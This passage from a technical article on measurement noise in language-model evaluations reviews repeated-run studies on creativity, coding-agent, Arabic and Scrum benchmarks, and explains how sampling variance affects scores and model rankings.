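If a prompt costs as much as ten responses, four samples per prompt is the best choice in the example. A budget that would buy 2,800 responses then covers 200 prompts and gives a standard error of 2.5 points for one model's score. With the same budget, one sample on each of 254 prompts gives 3.1 points, and ten samples on each of 140 prompts give 2.7, so drawing a few samples too many raises the standard error only slightly.

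Money may also be better spent on new questions or prompt wordings than on repeated samples. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU with different budgets. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot. That plan added questions first, then alternative prompt wordings once the questions ran out. When a language model grades the responses, its errors add variance that more samples may not reduce.

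Before comparing different models, an experimenter can test the analysis by comparing two sets of responses from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Only about 5% of such tests should show a significant difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered confidence intervals directly from the output of common evaluation software.

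The report should give the number of prompts, groups and samples per prompt, the sampling settings, both variances, and the paired difference with its interval for the stated target. In the example with ten samples and a correlation of 0.5, the difference could be reported like this: "Model A scored 3.1 points higher than model B on these 200 prompts (95% interval 0.7 to 5.5). For similar prompts in general, the interval is −1.7 to 7.9."

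## What repeated runs show about scores and rankings

Several research groups have repeated whole experiments. The same model's score changed by several points between runs in some experiments and barely changed in others.

### 12,000 lists of uses for a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues gave 12 chat models a version of the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test, that asked for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 responses to each from every model. An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average rating of its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas in each response, then split the variance of both measures by source.

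| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Repeated sampling accounts for a small share of the variation in originality scores, partly because responses contained an average of 48 ideas, and averaging over them cancels much of the variation between ideas. The originality of a single idea would therefore be far less predictable.

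The larger share for the number of ideas comes from a few models. The table below gives each model's averages and the standard deviation (SD) among responses to the same prompt. Each SD combines the published figures for the ten prompts.

| Model | Weights | Originality | SD | Ideas | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | open | 3.64 | 0.13 | 30 | 54 |
| GPT OSS 120B | open | 3.58 | 0.09 | 31 | 4 |
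| DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 | open | 3.53 | 0.12 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | open | 3.52 | 0.11 | 48 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 3.45 | 0.08 | 21 | 2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | open | 3.44 | 0.12 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 3.42 | 0.05 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 4.06 | 0.10 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | closed | 3.81 | 0.07 | 153 | 108 |
| Grok 4.1 | closed | 3.72 | 0.10 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 3.70 | 0.08 | 44 | 11 |
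| GPT 5.2 | closed | 3.63 | 0.05 | 158 | 32 |

GPT 5.1 and the two Qwen models account for about 93% of the sampling variance in the number of ideas. One response from Llama 3.3 70B gives a good estimate of how many ideas it usually lists, but one response from either Qwen model does not. On one prompt, Qwen 3 235B Thinking averaged 39 ideas with an SD of 137, so at least one response must have listed more than 500.

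A steady score can also be a sign that a model is repeating itself. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest standard deviation for originality among the open-weight models, and 64% of its ideas repeated its own earlier ones when differences in capitals and final punctuation were ignored. GPT 5.1 produced nearly five times as many ideas, and 99.5% of them were unique.

The variance shares depend heavily on the study's design. Haase and colleagues tested one task with one object. Their scoring system tended to favour longer ideas, and adjusting for length kept Gemini 3 Pro in first place but moved Qwen 3 235B Thinking up to third. They ran closed models with each provider's default settings and open-weight models in Ollama, so the share attributed to the model includes differences in temperature, system prompts and software. The share attributed to the prompt comes mostly from three prompts that pushed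 for unusual ideas. Without those three, the variance among the prompts' average scores would be about a seventh as large.

### How often one sample would reverse a ranking

Haase and colleagues found that Grok 4.1's rank varied far more between prompts than Gemini 3 Pro's, with variances of 8.32 and 0.18. Grok came first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, and 11th when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Gemma 3 27B was last on the basic prompt but fifth on the "most creative person" prompt, narrowly ahead of every other open-weight model. Haase and colleagues warn that a single sample could badly misplace a model such as Grok, but the variances are based on averages over many samples, so they don't measure how much rank changes from one sample to the next.

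Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, the published averages and SDs can be used to estimate how often single samples would give the wrong ranking. On the basic prompt, Qwen 3 235B averaged 3.48 with reasoning and 3.39 without. One sample from each would put them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. For GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 3.42 and 3.39, this would happen 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was so far ahead of the second-best model that one sample from each would almost always rank them correctly.

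Using all ten prompts with one sample each reduces the risk of ranking the two Qwen versions in the wrong order to about 1%. DeepSeek and the Qwen version without reasoning would still swap places about 40% of the time, because their overall averages differ by only 0.01.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the largest study of repeated runs on open-weight models, tested coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check the solutions. The study compared Qwen3-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2. Each model ran at two temperature settings and in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. Ten runs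 of each combination produced 60,000 attempts, with an average of 31 tool calls each.

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and scaffold. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, so a reported improvement of that size may be only noise.

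Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between DeepSWE-preview's runs. In the nano-agent scaffold, the model solved 20.4% of the issues at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both settings.

The scaffold determined whether a single run could reliably rank two models. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, so any single run of each would have put Devstral-2 first. In R2E-Gym, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%, and a single run of each would have reversed the order about 41% of the time.

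Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting an improvement with 80% probability takes 36 runs per agent if the improvement is 1 point, nine if it is 2 points, two if it is 5 points and one if it is 10 points. These numbers apply only to the same 500 issues.

The runs usually diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "Let me search" run looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The "Let me check" run searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

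Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer tasks amplify such differences, which is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Early divergence alone is also weak evidence, because sampled responses often diverge early and still reach the same answer.

Scores on AIME, which has 30 mathematics problems, can vary even more. If the average within-prompt variance were 0.15, as in the previous section's example, a single run's score would have an SD of 7.1 points. Averaging eight samples per problem would reduce that to 2.5 points. *Jais 3* (2026) reports using eight samples per AIME problem for the open-weight Jais 3 models.

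### Benchmarks where one run was nearly enough

The same developers also ran each of six models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, three times per Arabic benchmark, changing only the random seed. For almost 90% of the results, the standard deviation of the three scores was below 1 point. Even then, the best and worst of three runs can differ by nearly 2 points.

Most of the exceptions were on small benchmarks. The average SD was 3.1 points on AA-LCR-Ar, which has 100 questions about long documents, and 1.3 on a culture test with 180 questions. On ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, it was about 0.2. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models scored 66.0% and 66.3% on the long-document test, with SDs of about 4 points, so the difference doesn't show which is better. On ArabicMMLU they scored 83.2% and 85.3%, so one run of each would have been enough to rank them.

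Model rankings were also stable in a test of knowledge about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) gave three models 993 questions five times with each of three prompts. Gemini 3 Flash always came first, GPT-5 mini second and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 third. DeepSeek was the only open-weight model, and they used it through a hosted service. Its scores had an SD of 0.17 to 0.34 points, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that gave DeepSeek its best score, GPT-5 mini was only 1.7 points ahead, but with this many questions that gap was enough to keep the order the same.

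Vilar and colleagues compared topics using eight questions each, too few to support their conclusion that the weaknesses they found on particular topics must be stable too. One changed answer moves a topic's score by 12.5 points, even if the total over 993 questions hardly changes.

*HEPToolBench 1.2*, the particle-physics benchmark described earlier, shows that one run can be enough for one conclusion but not for another. Its main experiment compared models writing software commands themselves with models filling in named fields that a program turned into commands. Using the fields raised the number of successes from 21 to 159 out of 210. In the five repeated runs, no model's total varied by more than three of the 28 tasks, so chance can't explain an effect of that size.

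The three best models passed 20, 19 and 19 tasks, too close to rank with one run each. Llama 3.3 70B passed 14 tasks on a local computer and 16 through a hosting service. Its total ranged from 13 to 16 when the researchers repeated the local test, so the hosting may not have caused the difference.

Large differences between agents can also persist across repeated runs. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models controlling a simulated household robot recognize when they have finished a task. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B achieved the required result in 39.2% of 1,000 episodes, but both achieved it and reported it correctly in only 18.9%. Chen and colleagues report that the main patterns of failure stayed the same in the open-weight models they reran.

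A study that runs each model once cannot show whether its ranking of the models is stable. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked 12 models to propose equations for predicting whether travellers go by car, bus, air or rail. In one experiment, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 proposed the equations that fit the data best. The researchers ran every query once, which they say was to improve replicability. However, many equations are reasonable for such data, and equations from a second run of any of the models might have fit better or worse.

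### Why some scores vary more than others

The number of prompts explains much of the pattern. The SD of a single run is the square root of W/n, where W is the average within-prompt variance and n is the number of prompts. W is 0 if every prompt always gives the same result and 0.25 if every result is a coin toss. Solving for W using the published SDs gives a rough value for each benchmark. The last column shows how large the gap between two models with the same SD must be for a single run of each on the same prompts to show a significant difference.

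| Benchmark | Prompts | SD of one run (points) | Estimated W | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench, tasks passed | 28 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 9.3 |
| AA-LCR-Ar (Jais 3) | 100 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| Scrum questions, DeepSeek only | 993 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| ArabicMMLU (Jais 3) | 14,455 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The needed gap depends on both the number of prompts and how predictable the result on each prompt is. SWE-bench Verified has half as many prompts as the Scrum test, which alone would make its standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. The actual standard deviation is at least four times as large because the result on each prompt is also much less predictable.

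Task length may be one reason some benchmarks have a higher W. The two with the highest W require either dozens of tool calls or reasoning about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents, while the Scrum questions only require choosing among a few options. Difficulty also matters, because a model that is right 91% of the time, as DeepSeek was on the Scrum test, can have a W of at most 0.08, whereas one that solves a third of its tasks can reach 0.22. None of these studies varied length while keeping difficulty the same, so the separate effects of length and difficulty are unknown.

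Open-ended tasks leave more room for variation, but the score may not reflect it. In the bottle experiment, a response could contain entirely new ideas and still have nearly the same average originality. In some models, the number of ideas, which the prompt left open, varied far more than average originality did.

How a benchmark awards points also affects how much its scores vary between runs. HEPToolBench grades each task as a pass or fail and also gives partial credit. Over the same five runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for the partial-credit score and 3.4 for the percentage of tasks passed. One wrong field can turn a pass into a fail while lowering the partial-credit score only slightly.

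### Stable averages with changing answers

A benchmark score can stay the same while many individual results change, because new successes offset new failures. In an early example with a closed model, *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite. Each run solved between 52 and 56 issues (17.3% to 18.7%), but together the runs solved 98 different issues.

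In the same results, one run solved 17.9% of the issues on average, and two runs together solved 23.9%. Each run in a pair therefore solved some issues that the other missed, amounting to about 6% of all the issues. Two runs disagreed on about 36 issues, although their totals were never more than four apart. With that much disagreement, independent runs would normally have an SD of about 1.4 points, but the six scores had an SD of only 0.5, probably partly by luck.

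The open-weight agents in the newer study varied even more between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the issues on average. In a set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it solved 37.4% in some attempts but not others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% on average and had mixed outcomes for 27.1%. According to the paper's detailed results, the largest gap between the average and the share solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 points, although its introduction and conclusion describe that figure as the largest gap between the best and worst cases.

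Two runs are expected to disagree on a share of 2W of the prompts. With a W of 0.11, that is 22% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 110 issues, but the total number they solve typically differs by only about ten. A single run can therefore give a fairly good estimate of an agent's overall success rate but be a poor guide to which issues it can solve. This matters when studying a model's failures, because many of the issues it fails in one run would be solved in the next.

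A model's responses can vary even when its score stays the same. In a separate test for HEPToolBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered one request for particle-physics commands 100 times and failed every time. All 100 responses broke the software's rules for commands or formatting, but only 58 also had missing or incorrect physics content. A reader of one response would have correctly concluded that the model fails this task, but could easily have misjudged whether it usually gets the physics right.
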